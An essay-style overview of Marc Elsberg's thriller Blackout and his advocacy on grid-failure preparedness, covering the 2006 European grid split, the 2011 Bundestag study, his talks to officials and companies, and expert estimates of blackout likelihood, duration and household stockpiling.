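# Marc Elsberg's public advocacy on blackout preparedness and critical infrastructure

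## The 2012 novel and the grid failure it describes

Marc Elsberg is the pen name of Marcus Rafelsberger, an Austrian writer born in Vienna in 1967. He worked in advertising in Vienna and Hamburg, wrote a column for the newspaper *Der Standard*, and published a satire and several crime novels under his own name before *Blackout* appeared in 2012. In the thriller, a cyberattack shuts down power grids across nearly all of Europe in winter. The book became a bestseller, and ministries, regulators and utilities began inviting him to speak about preparing for grid failure.

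WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Blackout (Elsberg novel)* credits the book's realism to interviews with intelligence and computer-security officials. The settings also suggest research. The opening chapters take place in the control center of the Italian grid operator Terna, a Danube power station at Ybbs-Persenbeug, and the control room at Brauweiler near Cologne, whose display board Elsberg describes as sixteen meters by four. However, the paperback edition carries a notice that the book makes no claim to be factual, although it mentions real companies. Readers need some knowledge of how a grid fails to separate the engineering from the plot.

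### How a grid collapses and why it restarts slowly

A blackout is an unplanned, long and widespread collapse of the power supply. It differs from a local outage, which a repair crew can usually fix within hours, and from a power shortage (in German, *Mangellage*), which authorities expect and manage by rationing or planned cuts.

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to generate as much as customers consume at every moment. The generators in continental Europe turn in step, at a speed that produces alternating current at 50 hertz. When consumption exceeds generation, the rotors' kinetic energy covers the gap, which slows them down and lowers the grid frequency. When generation exceeds consumption, they speed up and the frequency rises. Operators can therefore judge the balance of the whole system from its frequency. In the novel, an industry lobbyist explains this to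 the German interior minister by comparing frequency to blood pressure, which makes a patient collapse if it is too high or too low.

Protective devices disconnect equipment before it is damaged. UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, gave the limits that applied in the 2000s in its investigation, *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*. Generators were meant to stay connected between 47.5 and 51.5 hertz. At 49.5 hertz, automatic systems switched off the pumps that fill storage reservoirs. Near 49 hertz, they began to cut off customers in steps, a measure called load shedding. Power lines have separate protection that opens the circuit when the current gets too high.

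When a line on the transmission grid (the high-voltage network that carries power across regions and borders) disconnects, its load shifts at once to the remaining lines. One of those may then exceed its own limit and disconnect too, shifting still more load onto the rest. Operators guard against this kind of cascading failure with the "N-1" rule, which requires that the loss of any single line, transformer or power station not set off a cascade.

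Bialek (2024) counted seven blackouts between August and October 2003, affecting 112 million people in Europe and North America. All of them began in transmission, and none of the regions lacked power stations. One started with a line failure in Switzerland at about three in the morning. The Italian system then separated from its neighbors and went almost completely dark, according to the *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) by AEEG, the Italian energy regulator. Nine years later, Elsberg published his novel, which opens with a similar loss of power across Italy.

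Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to produce it. A coal or nuclear plant runs its pumps and controls on outside power and can take hours or days to return to full output. Many hydroelectric stations and some gas turbines can start without outside power. Operators begin with those, connect just enough customers to give the generators a steady load, and gradually expand this island of restored power. Two islands can join only when their frequencies and phases match. Elsberg's characters explain most of this correctly. Puleo, Mütherig and Zdrallek argue in the German political journal APuZ (2024) that critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, must get power back first, and that this requires emergency plans tested beforehand.

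### The disturbance of 4 November 2006

"This is worse than 2006," one of Elsberg's control-room operators groans as the screens turn red, referring to a real event that began with a cruise ship.

In September 2006 the Meyer shipyard asked the German grid operator E.ON Netz to disconnect a double 380-kilovolt line between Conneforde and Diele so that the *Norwegian Pearl* could travel down the river Ems to the North Sea. E.ON Netz had done this several times before. It checked the plan, told the neighboring operators TenneT and RWE TSO, and set the disconnection for 01:00 on 5 November. On 3 November the yard asked to move it three hours earlier. E.ON Netz agreed but didn't inform its neighbors until 19:00 on 4 November, too late to reduce the power trade already scheduled between Germany and the Netherlands.

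Staff at E.ON Netz assumed from experience, without calculating, that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule. They switched off the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. The flow on the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which linked the E.ON and RWE grids, jumped by more than 600 megawatts. The line's protection was set to 3,000 amperes at E.ON's end but only 2,100 at RWE's. E.ON Netz told the investigators that its dispatchers did not know the lower value. RWE TSO replied that it had supplied the figure years earlier and had mentioned the settings again by telephone that evening.

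Shortly after 22:05 the current passed RWE's warning level, and RWE TSO called for urgent action. At 22:10 the E.ON dispatchers connected two busbars (the heavy conductors that join lines inside a substation) at Landesbergen. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 amperes. It rose by 67, and the line disconnected two seconds later. After another fifteen seconds the European grid had broken into three parts, as UCTE reconstructed from recordings:

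| Area | Generation before the split | Imbalance after it | Frequency reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 182,700 MW | about 8,900 MW short | about 49 Hz |
| North-East | 62,300 MW | surplus of similar size | about 51.4 Hz |
| South-East | 29,100 MW | about 800 MW short | about 49.7 Hz |

In the western area, automatic systems and operators cut about 17,000 megawatts of consumption, almost twice the missing import, because some 10,900 megawatts of generation in the area also dropped out. Much of that generation came from small wind and heat-and-power units that were not required to withstand so low a frequency. More than 15 million households lost power. The operators rejoined the three areas after 38 minutes and restored normal conditions everywhere in under two hours.

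UCTE used data from its own member companies and did not audit the data. But ERGEG, the European energy regulators' group, also traced the disturbance to northern Germany and described the same split of the grid into three parts.

Elsberg retells the episode in a paragraph and gets the chain of causes right but several details wrong. He says fifteen million people were affected, but UCTE counted fifteen million households, so he understates the number of people, probably by half or more. He writes that E.ON switched off the line without warning its neighbors, but they had three hours' notice and agreed to the step. He also says the next line overloaded immediately, when it took half an hour, and places the outages in the middle block instead of the western one.

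More importantly, Elsberg and UCTE differ on how close Europe came to total failure. Elsberg writes that operators narrowly averted it, while UCTE credited the automatic cuts with preventing a Europe-wide blackout. Both readings have some support. A routine switching operation, on a night with no storm and no equipment fault, split a system serving about 450 million people. Yet the defenses worked, and large parts of the grid kept running and could help restart the rest. A novelist who wants a Europe-wide blackout to last longer than an evening has to find a way to disable those defenses.

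### The attack in the novel

The novel begins on a cold Friday evening in February, when electricity demand peaks and supply is already strained. Low rivers have nearly halved hydroelectric output, and Russia has been restricting gas deliveries for three weeks. An operator in Rome sees the grid frequency jump, and automatic shutdowns black out northern Italy. Soon more than thirty million people are without power. Sweden's grid fails at almost the same time. Within 45 minutes, only the Iberian Peninsula and parts of Britain still have electricity.

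Piero Manzano, an Italian programmer and former hacker, uncovers the cause when he discovers that someone has manipulated the smart meters in people's homes. A smart meter is a digital electricity meter that communicates with the utility, and some models let the utility disconnect a customer remotely. The attackers have used this function to cut off large numbers of customers in Italy and Sweden. This explains why, in the first chapters, an engineer at Ybbs-Persenbeug hears his generators racing, as if many customers had suddenly been disconnected, while his colleagues' screens show a falling frequency. The attackers have also tampered with the control software of power stations, so operators react to false readings and cannot bring their plants back online.

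The physics of the novel's opening is sound. Many real meters can disconnect customers remotely, and a sudden loss of demand does raise the grid's frequency. The 2006 grid split gives some idea of the scale needed. In the north-eastern area, a surplus equal to about 15 percent of generation raised the frequency to 51.4 hertz, a tenth of a hertz below the upper limit for generators. The novel doesn't exaggerate the speed either, since the real grid split in seconds.

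The rest is invented for the plot. One small group takes control of millions of meters in two countries, plants code in power stations across the continent, and keeps both secret until it sets them off together. Epp (2019), in *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review*, fairly calls the attackers a terrorist group and the book a conspiracy thriller. Police come to suspect Manzano and hunt him across Europe. Hausknecht (2023), reviewing the novel at the University of Trier, says readers may dismiss some strands as sensationalism but thinks Elsberg conveys a real danger in networked systems. Geier and Lauwe, writing on civil protection in APuZ, consider any long and widespread outage improbable.

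After the lights go out, fuel and telephones are the next to fail. Fifteen minutes into the blackout, a motorway filling station near Lindau has no power to pump fuel from its full underground tanks. At a car crash in Milan, a truck driver cannot get a mobile signal. That night, an official in Berlin warns that much of the population may have no running water by morning. Over the following days, cash and food run short, hoarding turns into looting and riots, and several nuclear plants come close to disaster as their cooling falters.

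### The parliamentary study of 2011

A study for the German parliament had described much the same sequence the year before the novel came out. Researchers at the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), a unit of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wrote it, and parliament published it as *Gefährdung und Verletzbarkeit moderner Gesellschaften* (2011), "The Endangerment and Vulnerability of Modern Societies". A book edition by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues followed, titled *Was bei einem Blackout geschieht* ("What Happens in a Blackout"). Thomas Petermann, who led the project, presented the results at a joint public session of the Bundestag's interior and research committees in May 2011, according to TAB's newsletter.

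Petermann's team assumed a power failure of at least two weeks across several German states and did not specify its cause. They examined seven areas: telecommunications, transport, water, food, health care, finance and, as a case study, prisons. They commissioned four outside studies, collected information from companies and agencies, and interviewed specialists, though some they approached declined to take part. They reviewed research on how people behave in other kinds of disaster, because hardly any existed on power failures.

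Their timeline, drawn from the Deutscher Bundestag paper, runs roughly as follows:

| Time since the failure | Expected consequences |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Landline phones go dead, mobile networks overload, electric trains stop, most filling stations close |
| Hours | Water reserves and backup power run down; higher districts get no water at all |
| 24 hours | Most doctors' offices and pharmacies shut; dialysis centers and nursing homes partly evacuate; car traffic thins out |
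| 2 days | Most food warehouses lose backup power |
| A few days | Shop shelves empty, many banks close, cash runs short |
| End of first week | Medical care largely collapses without help from outside |

Some systems keep working in this account. Large airports maintain a basic service, and banks can still settle payments with each other, although their customers cannot get their money. Germany also holds large fuel reserves, and tanker trucks can fill up by gravity at above-ground depots, but deliveries are hard to coordinate when nobody can telephone. Emergency services would also struggle to coordinate, because the base stations of their new digital radio network had batteries for two hours, whereas the old analog relays had lasted four to eight.

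Petermann and colleagues concluded that such an outage might be improbable but would be a national catastrophe, which the authorities could mitigate but not control. This conclusion is an informed judgment. The team could check how long a battery lasts or how much diesel a hospital stores, but they had no outage of comparable length to study, since earlier ones had lasted a few days at most. They also noted that nobody had yet modeled how a long power failure would affect the water system.

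Elsberg's sequence of failures in water, fuel, telephones, cash and food matches the best study available when he published. He departs from it on how people behave, depicting more looting than its evidence suggests. The TAB researchers expected some aggression but also cooperation and willingness to help, and they called the common assumption that crowds would be mostly antisocial or panicked largely questionable.

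The novel's nuclear storyline matches none of the seven areas, but it has a real basis. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the cooling pumps still need power, and the loss of that power led to the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. European plants keep diesel generators for this purpose, so the plot requires the backup to fail at several sites within the same two weeks.

The dates would have allowed Elsberg to use the study, but the close resemblance does not show that he did, because anyone who works out what water pumps, petrol pumps and cash machines run on will arrive at much the same list.

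## How a novelist became a speaker to officials and utilities, 2012 to 2021

In 2012 the German magazine *Bild der Wissenschaft* named *Blackout* the most exciting science book of the year. The prize placed the thriller among works of popular science, despite the disclaimer in its paperback edition. Conference organizers could also cite the prize when introducing Elsberg. The European Forum Alpbach, a yearly conference in Tyrol, mentions it alongside his breakthrough on its speaker page, *Marc ELSBERG*, and calls him a "Pioneering Thinker".

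In 2021 Elsberg's publisher, Penguin Random House, claimed that the book had reached millions of readers, but did not say how many copies it had sold. The publisher also claimed almost 200 weeks on the bestseller list of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, or nearly four of the nine years since publication. New readers and event organizers kept finding the book long after the reviews had stopped.

### The speaking engagements

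The main record of the talks is *An acknowledged expert*, a page on Marc Elsberg's own website. He counts "over 198 speeches since 2013" and more than 80 forums and corporate or institutional events. He lists 27 undated engagements, one of which is an article for the company RADAR Cyber Security rather than a talk. In the list, he calls the German interior ministry by a name it used only from 2018 to 2021. If he compiled the list in those years, he had averaged two or three talks a month since 2013.

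The 26 talks sort as follows, with companies placed by their home country:

| Type of host | Germany | Austria | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and civil protection | Interior ministry, Foreign Office, BBK (twice) | City of Vienna | |
| Energy regulator | Federal Network Agency | | |
| Power companies | RWE | Austrian Power Grid, EVN | Vattenfall |
| Armed forces | | Austrian Armed Forces | |
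| Other companies | AEG, BASF, KfW, Siemens, Telekom, TÜV Rheinland | | Helvetia, Infinigate, Oracle |
| Universities | Hamburg University of Technology | | |
| Forums, fairs and associations | CeBIT, Future Forum Public Security | Salzburg Trilog, Foreign Policy and United Nations Association | Symposium of Privacy and Security |

Companies hosted half of these talks, almost twice as many as the government bodies, the regulator and the army combined. Several of the talks had little to do with power cuts. Elsberg spoke to the software company Oracle about data protection, joined a panel in Salzburg on good leadership, and discussed *Zero*, his later novel about big data, with the United Nations Association. The figure of 198 therefore covers his whole career as a speaker, so the number of talks on grid failure must be smaller.

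The official engagements also differ in weight. At the Foreign Office he gave a reading, which is a cultural event. The interior ministry entry refers to a congress of the Future Forum Public Security, which is also listed separately, so the two entries may overlap. At the BBK, Germany's Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance, he spoke once on a panel and once gave a lecture titled "Is it all just fiction?". At the Federal Network Agency, which regulates Germany's electricity grids, he gave a lecture followed by a panel discussion. The session in Vienna sounds closest to a working meeting, since the mayor, senior officials, city councillors, company executives and data security experts took part.

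Other sources support parts of Elsberg's list. Deutsche Telekom's *Marc Elsberg*, an interview on the company's website, shows that Telekom sought him out, though it does not document the reading he lists. The heads of the BBK and the Federal Network Agency and a former mayor of Vienna later wrote essays for a new edition of the novel, so he had contact with them too. No record from the host has turned up for the talks to the interior ministry, the Foreign Office, Austrian Power Grid or the Austrian army's Cyber Security Week. Closed events often leave no public record, so this is only weak evidence against the list. The list does not include the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, and no record of a talk to it has turned up elsewhere.

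Elsberg's list leaves out two university talks, which is one reason to believe him, since someone padding a record would be unlikely to omit them. On 5 February 2015 he lectured at the University of Hamburg on the opportunities and risks of digitalized energy grids, in a series run by a graduate school for smart-grid research, whose poster survives. He also spoke at FH Aachen in 2017. Speaker pages at other conferences are less useful as confirmation. re:comm's *Marc Elsberg* calls him a "sought-after expert", the same phrase as on his own site, and was probably adapted from his publicity.

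### The evening at FH Aachen

In 2017, more than 500 people came to hear Elsberg in the main building of FH Aachen, a university of applied sciences in western Germany. During the event, the projector, computers and loudspeakers went dead. A technical fault had caused a real power failure, according to the university's magazine, *Dimensionen* (2017). A team from the Technisches Hilfswerk, the federal agency for technical relief, was there to demonstrate its mobile generator and soon restored the power.

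The university had made "Blackout" its theme of the year after being among the winners of "Eine Uni, ein Buch" ("One University, One Book"), a competition run by the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit*. Elsberg presented the novel and described his research, including many months of conversations with energy industry specialists. He then discussed threats to public infrastructure with the university's researchers. The magazine's editorial linked the theme to the work of Marko Schuba, a professor who leads an IT forensics group, which investigates computers after an attack.

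For the university's fiftieth anniversary, staff retold the story of Elsberg's visit. Their account also names Hans Höfken, who trains students in IT security with Schuba, his colleague, and quotes Schuba saying that projects like this prepare students well for their profession. It opens with the lights going out but omits the technical fault and the relief team, so a reader could easily suspect a stunt or an attack.

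The evening clearly worked as a public event, bringing IT researchers and relief workers together with an audience that few lectures on grid security would attract. Its results are much harder to judge. The FH Aachen reporter soon moved on to the duty of scientists to explain their work and to the university's research on solar power and biogas, and returned to the novel only at the end, granting that it exaggerates its subject. The article includes nothing that Elsberg and the researchers said to each other, and no sign that the university changed its own emergency plans.

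### The premium edition and the television series

On 25 October 2021 Penguin Random House reissued the novel as a "premium edition" of 896 pages, about a hundred of them extras. Elsberg added a short story set ten years after the blackout. Five guests contributed essays. Ranga Yogeshwar, a physicist and science journalist, wrote on "the new dependence", and Jürgen Weiss of Harvard Business School on blackouts in the new world of energy. The other three held or had held public office:

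| Contributor | Office | Title of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Jochen Homann | President, Federal Network Agency | "Blackout: Still Highly Topical" |
| Michael Häupl | Former mayor of Vienna | "A New Dynamic" |
| Armin Schuster | President, BBK | "From the Specialist Niche into Public Debate" |

The publisher's free sample contains only the essays' titles, and each essay is three to seven pages long. Schuster's title seems to credit the novel with bringing the subject to non-specialists. It could also mean that the subject had reached a wider audience for several reasons, including the novel.

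The contributions do show how respectable the book had become. Two serving heads of federal agencies, one responsible for regulating the power grid and the other for civil protection, wrote for an edition of a commercial thriller that opens with a grid collapse. They probably would not have done so if they had thought the book misleading. But an essay in a celebratory edition is also a courtesy, and contributors would not be expected to argue there that the book made no difference.

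A television series based on the novel, starring Moritz Bleibtreu, came out the same year. The premium edition includes stills, recipes for a power cut, and a conversation in which Elsberg and the series' makers discuss the difficulties of filming during the Covid pandemic. In 2021 the BBK also published a cookbook, *Kochen ohne Strom* ("Cooking Without Electricity"), which sold well the following year, as Genner and Spissinger mention in APuZ.

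### Attention and preparedness

By then the novel had become a standard way to introduce the subject. Genner and Spissinger, who study how the political right uses fear of blackouts, open their article with its plot. The University of Bremen's *We Are Turning Hamburg off Now*, an interview in which the engineer Kai Michels and the legal scholar Dennis-Kenji Kipker discuss how great the danger is, also opens with the plot. In the same issue of APuZ, Geier and Lauwe write that people in crisis management and civil protection read the novel intensively.

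Geier and Lauwe also state that the novel builds on the findings of the Bundestag's study of a long power failure, though they offer no proof that Elsberg used it. If they are right, some of what he told officials came from parliament's own research, and officials were more likely to finish reading the novel than the study.

All of this shows that the book and the talks drew attention, but no document has turned up that gives either as the reason for a plan, an exercise or a budget, which would be evidence of influence. Some of the most important German preparations came before the novel. In 2004, before Elsberg lectured on blackouts at the BBK, the agency and the interior ministry held the first LÜKEX, an exercise in which federal, state and local authorities dealt with a widespread power failure in an extreme winter. The exercise led to a crisis manual on power failures, published in 2010,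 which authorities and companies used for years as a central guide.

In Austria, too, a campaign was already under way in the army's magazine, *Truppendienst*, which began a series on blackouts in its first issue of 2012. The opening article, in Truppendienst (2012), cites a website consulted on 12 December 2011, so work on it had started before the novel appeared. It deals with many of the same subjects as the novel. It recounts the grid failures of 2003 and 2006 and criticizes the hasty introduction of smart meters, the devices that the attackers manipulate in the novel. It calls on the army to rehearse with the emergency services and on households to keep supplies. It also reports a model's estimate that a blackout across Austria starting at nine on a November morning would cost about 180 million euros if it lasted an hour and 890 million if it lasted a day.

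Herbert Saurugg, an army major and one of the two authors of the series, reviewed what had happened since in Truppendienst (2014). He called blackouts largely a niche topic at the start of 2012, which fits the title of Schuster's essay. He then listed a number of concrete changes:

- The province of Lower Austria subsidized emergency generators for farmers, and its civil protection association published a blackout guide in June 2013.
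- In November 2013, 200 people from more than a hundred organizations attended a national workshop on preparing for a Europe-wide power failure, part of an initiative that Saurugg had started.
- The Swiss army made operations after a blackout a priority for 2013.
- The Bundeswehr was setting up three companies of reservists for disaster relief in Germany, with a blackout as their first exercise scenario.

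These changes came soon after the novel and are the kind that would count as influence, but Saurugg does not mention Elsberg. He attributes the greater awareness among Austrian crisis and emergency organizations partly to the talks, conversations and articles that he and his co-author on the series produced. He has an interest in that explanation, just as Elsberg's publisher has an interest in crediting Elsberg. The timing does not show which explanation is right, but it makes Elsberg's lectures a less likely cause than his book, because he counts his speeches only from 2013 and some of these measures must have been in preparation before then.

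Grid operators had their own reasons to worry. Saurugg cites reports by the German regulator of four very critical situations between New Year's Eve 2011 and March 2013. The operator TenneT had intervened to stabilize its grid twice in 2003, 290 times in 2010 and about a thousand times in 2011. In May 2013 a control command from a gas network in southern Germany accidentally entered the Austrian power grid and set off so many stray signals that operators had to switch from automatic to manual control. In response to this fault, the companies involved improved their communication with each other, the clearest example in Saurugg's review of a change in practice with a known cause.

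Three years later Saurugg was much gloomier. In Truppendienst in 2017 he acknowledged that a marginal topic had gained much attention, asked whether Austria was better prepared than five years before, and answered "Nein!" His main example was the army, which had assured mayors and district officials that it could support them in a long blackout without outside supplies. An internal project found this too optimistic. The army no longer had independent stocks of fuel and food, and its barracks would become unusable if water and sewage services failed. He also cited a study of Austrian households in which about a third of the population expected to run out of food by the fourth day, and almost two thirds after a week.

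His verdict calls for some caution because he gives no figures for 2012 and so cannot show that nothing had improved. The generators and guides he had listed in 2014 presumably still existed. He was also campaigning for more preparation, and answering "yes" would not have helped his case. Yet he was an officer criticizing his own army in its own magazine, and his finding about its supplies is specific. The army could have held workshops and hosted Elsberg at its Cyber Security Week while still lacking the fuel to leave its barracks.

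Saurugg went on to make blackouts his profession. The index of posts on his website, *Blogbeiträge*, includes yearly collections of interviews and talks, and one headline is a prediction of a blackout within five years. In slides for a talk in May 2022, he warned against the "turkey illusion", the mistake of a turkey that trusts its owner more with every feeding until the day before Thanksgiving. He argued that what mattered was whether people would be prepared. By then, Elsberg had been asking his audiences a similar question for almost a decade.

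## What Elsberg argues about networked systems and preparedness

Elsberg has maintained since the novel came out that a long power failure could really happen. The Austrian technology site futurezone headlined an interview on 3 April 2012 "Ein totaler Stromausfall ist realistisch" ("A total power failure is realistic"). His accompanying arguments have changed over the years.

When Deutsche Telekom interviewed Elsberg, between *Zero* (2014) and his gene-technology thriller *Helix* (2016), he talked mostly about data protection and automation, and treated a blackout as a reminder of what people have to lose. In 2019 or soon after, Steinke quoted him on the grid as a target in *In the heart of Hertz*, an article for the magazine of the car-parts maker Schaeffler. By April 2022, when Europe feared losing its Russian gas, he was careful to distinguish blackouts from shortages and regional outages.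 His most recent talk was a keynote in June 2026 at a festival run by the Austrian newspaper *Kurier*. Gaul (2026) reported in *"Blackout"-Autor Marc Elsberg* that he discussed the grid alongside shipping, the ozone layer and the Rhine, and addressed business leaders and politicians directly.

He has consistently presented himself as a supporter of technology. He told Deutsche Telekom that he was "a big fan of progress" and worried about growing hostility to it in German-speaking countries. He wanted to draw attention to neglected risks without condemning the technology that creates them. He also said that his publisher had come up with the slogan "Is progress a step backwards?" and that it was meant as an open question.

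### Networks and spare capacity

Elsberg argues that connected systems bring large benefits, which people come to take for granted, but that the same connections carry a fault from one place to many others. He concludes that societies should look for the weak points before something fails. In 2026 he gave the example of a disruption that involved no attack. The container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021 and blocked it for six days. Hundreds of ships had to wait, and factories in Europe stopped production.

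The argument was not new in 2012. That year, Truppendienst argued that networking and computers had created dependencies that were very hard to understand, making complex systems more error-prone and less resilient.

Some of the best support for Elsberg's argument comes from a grid operator. In September 2022 the Austrian parliament hosted a discussion of a blackout study it had commissioned. Gerhard Christiner, technical director of the transmission grid operator Austrian Power Grid (APG), disputed the study's assessment of how secure Austria was, according to the Austrian Parliament's transcript, *Symposium Blackout und Versorgungssicherheit* (2022). He said that earlier generations had built reserves into the system, sometimes inefficiently, and that Austria had now used them up. He also said that for twenty years regulators had treated low grid costs as dogma and given safety criteria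 little weight. APG, he said, now had to correct the power stations' market-driven schedules to keep lines from overloading, at a cost of about 480 million euros. Christiner had a reason to stress the problem, because APG needs approval and money for new lines. But he was describing his own grid, and the cost of these corrections is a measurable sign of strain.

Connections also help systems recover, a point Elsberg tends to leave out. Steffen Bettin, one of the study's authors, told the symposium that the European network was generally beneficial because countries could constantly help each other, although it also let disturbances cross borders. Christiner said Austria could restart its grid more easily if a neighboring country still had power. Cutting connections would therefore remove some of the protection along with the risk. Keeping some spare capacity is a better remedy, and the German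 political monthly Blätter (2026) similarly argued that resilient societies cannot rely on efficiency alone.

### The power grid as a target

Elsberg told Steinke that shutting down the grid is "the fastest and most effective way to paralyze a society". Water, fuel, telephones, payments and hospitals all depend on electricity, so an attacker who brings down the grid doesn't need to attack them separately. The German parliament's 2011 study supports this, since it traced failures in all these services to the loss of power.

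But the argument concerns what would happen after a successful attack, not how hard it would be to carry one out. Elsberg also told Steinke that a study by the German parliament had confirmed that his scenario was possible. The study does support the consequences he describes, but TAB examined the effects of an outage and not its causes, so the study cannot confirm that hackers could black out Europe through its electricity meters.

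Specialists are divided on that question. Kai Michels, a control engineer interviewed by the University of Bremen, found the manipulation of meters plausible and thought a coordinated attack could do damage. He thought the control centers of large grids were very well protected, power stations slightly less so because manufacturers maintain them remotely, and small local operators probably least of all. He considered German nuclear plants immune because their controls still used 1970s switching technology without computers. This counts against the novel's nuclear storyline if the plants fail through hacking, but not if they lose power. His colleague Dennis-Kenji Kipker knew of no widespread attack on German infrastructure and said the dangers were real but hard to quantify.

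Bettin was more reserved. He told the Austrian Parliament that digital controls created new openings for attack and that popular literature, of which he named no example, had worked out such scenarios, but that it was still quite unclear what they would look like in reality. By contrast, two researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt considered cyberattacks a greater danger than technical failure in May 2025, shortly after the blackout in Spain and Portugal, according to *Media Response*, a summary by their research center, emergenCITY. Past outages offer little support for this forecast. Jaro Krieger-Lamina, Bettin's co-author, noted that large failures had typically begun with overloads that triggered protective devices. Hackers cut power in Ukraine in December 2016, but the outage lasted only hours.

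### Shortage and blackout

In April 2022 Elsberg said he considered a blackout worse than a shortage because authorities lose control in a blackout. They can plan for a shortage, he argued, and keep some control even if they have to cut off some customers temporarily. He also said that a power failure in one large city, or in part of a province, hardly counts as a blackout, because the surrounding areas can usually send help quickly.

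The researchers define the terms similarly. Krieger-Lamina told the Austrian Parliament that a blackout is unforeseeable almost by definition, since operators who saw one coming would act to stop it. Christiner also distinguished the two, but he connected them in a way Elsberg did not. He measured the security of supply by how far the system is from a blackout, and a scarcity of power stations or lines reduces that distance. He also expected a blackout to last several days only if Austria no longer had enough power stations to meet demand.

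Michels described a case between rationing and a blackout, in which operators see the frequency falling and have only minutes to disconnect an entire city to save the rest of the grid. He imagined them having to say, "We are turning Hamburg off now", and wondered whether they would dare. Such a cut is deliberate, like rationing, but the people affected would get no more warning than in a blackout.

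### How likely and how long

"It is possible, it can happen," Elsberg told Steinke about a blackout, adding that the cause could be natural or an attack. He does not estimate how likely a blackout is in his interviews. Nobody on the panel at the Austrian symposium disputed that one could happen, so his claim is uncontroversial but gives readers little basis for judging how much to worry.

The Austrian Parliament had commissioned its study from the Austrian Academy of Sciences and the Austrian Institute of Technology, mainly to learn whether expanding renewable energy would make blackouts more likely. The study was published in January 2022, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and did not examine how civil protection should respond to a blackout. It found that Austria's power supply was very secure by international standards, and that the grid would have to grow along with wind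 and solar power for the supply to stay that secure.

Krieger-Lamina said that nobody could calculate when the next blackout would come, rule one out in the next hour, or promise one within a given number of years. Austria had not had one since the 1950s, so there was no record from which to estimate how often they occur. He classed blackouts as low-probability, high-impact events, a category the risk researcher Ortwin Renn names after the sword of Damocles.

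Other experts also consider a blackout unlikely, but give no figures. Robert Schürhuber, an Austrian grid engineer, said in April 2022 that the probability had risen but was still small. He thought the grid was more likely to break into several parts, some unable to supply all their customers, than to fail across all of Austria. In APuZ, Geier and Lauwe consider a long and widespread outage unlikely despite growing risks from natural disasters, cyberattacks and wars. Christiner did not expect a blackout in the foreseeable future. He pointed to automatic defenses that start when the grid frequency falls by 0.2 hertz and said they had held in every recent crisis.

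The Austrian army reached a more alarming conclusion. Philipp Eder, head of military strategy at the defense ministry, said that its own and outside experts had rated the risk very high. He gave no probability or duration, which makes his statement hard to compare with the others. He also said that soldiers hate to be surprised, and an organization with that outlook tends to prepare for bad cases even if they are rare.

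The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW, 2025) called the outage that hit Spain and Portugal for about ten hours in 2025 extremely unusual and unlikely. Rare events do happen, so one such outage does not prove that experts had underestimated the probability.

The experts disagree with the novel more about how long a blackout would last than about how likely one is. Christiner's staff practice restarting the Austrian grid on a simulator. The best group needed 10 hours, and others can take 25 to 30. Krieger-Lamina recalled that people used to talk of two or three weeks without power, but he now expected hours or, at most, a very few days. Herbert Saurugg, the former army major who now campaigns on blackouts, was more pessimistic. In slides from September 2022, he allowed up to several days for power to return in Austria and about a week for Europe, if the infrastructure was undamaged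 (Saurugg, 2022). He added several more days for telecommunications, and weeks or months for deliveries of goods to return to normal.

A simulator cannot show whether technicians could reach their posts or phone each other. Michels made a similar point about Germany, where operators had tested their emergency plans only in theory. The figure of 10 to 30 hours may well be too optimistic. Still, reaching the novel's two weeks would require serious physical damage, a shortage of power stations or the kind of hidden sabotage Elsberg invented.

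His examples in 2026 fit the shorter estimates much better. According to Gaul, he described card payments failing at once, refrigerators stopping, toilets flushing only once, traffic becoming dangerous without signals, and people being stuck in elevators for up to two days because the fire service could not reach them all. Apart from the longest elevator waits, all of this could happen in an outage as long as the one Christiner's staff train for.

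### Food and water at home

Elsberg told Deutsche Telekom that since researching the novel he had kept the officially recommended two weeks of food at home. He did not consider this much, because "our mothers" had stored as much in their pantries. When the interviewer asked how much room this left for optimism, he replied that optimism should not be confused with irresponsibility. He said that reserves of food, money, friends or fitness let people relax and therefore be more optimistic.

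A few years later he told Steinke that he had food and water for about ten days, along with matches, a flashlight and a crank radio. In 2022 he referred households to the advice of ministries and civil protection associations, and added that the pandemic had shown supplies are useful in other crises too.

The BBK has also shortened its official recommendation from 14 days to ten, and says that even three days' worth helps. Elsberg's two weeks of food exceed the current advice, and his later ten days match it. When the University of Bremen asked its two experts about the 14-day recommendation, Michels was still thinking about it, and Kipker, who works on critical infrastructure, had never considered following it himself.

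Water matters more than food. GfKV, an Austrian association for crisis preparedness, notes that people can survive for weeks without eating but are in mortal danger after about three days without drinking. It recommends two liters per person per day, for at least three to five days. A family of four therefore needs eight liters a day:

| Days | Water for four people | 1.5-liter bottles |
|---|---|---|
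| 3 | 24 liters | 16 |
| 10 | 80 liters | 54 |
| 14 | 112 liters | 75 |

Three days' water fits under a kitchen table, but two weeks' supply weighs 112 kilograms and would be awkward to store in a small apartment. That doesn't include water for washing or flushing. GfKV suggests that people without the space keep buckets or folding canisters to fetch water from an emergency supply point.

If the engineers are right about the restart, three days of supplies would cover the outage itself. The case for ten or more days rests on Saurugg's expectation that shops will take much longer to recover than the grid. Some people store much more. *Angst vor dem Blackout* ("Fear of the Blackout") describes a man with 400 liters of water in his cellar, enough for a family of four for fifty days at GfKV's rate. He is convinced that the day will come, but keeping a pantry like Elsberg's doesn't require that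 belief.

### What he asks of governments and companies

Elsberg says much less about what states and grid operators should do. In the Telekom interview, he urged people to be careful with their data and take part in public debate, and he hoped that small gestures, such as using fewer loyalty cards, would send a signal to companies and authorities. He made his clearest appeal to those in power in 2026, saying "Wir können es, wenn wir wollen" ("We can do it if we want to"). According to Gaul, he cited two past successes as support. Scientists recognized the ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol against the chemicals responsible. The Rhine, once heavily polluted, now has water of almost drinking quality.

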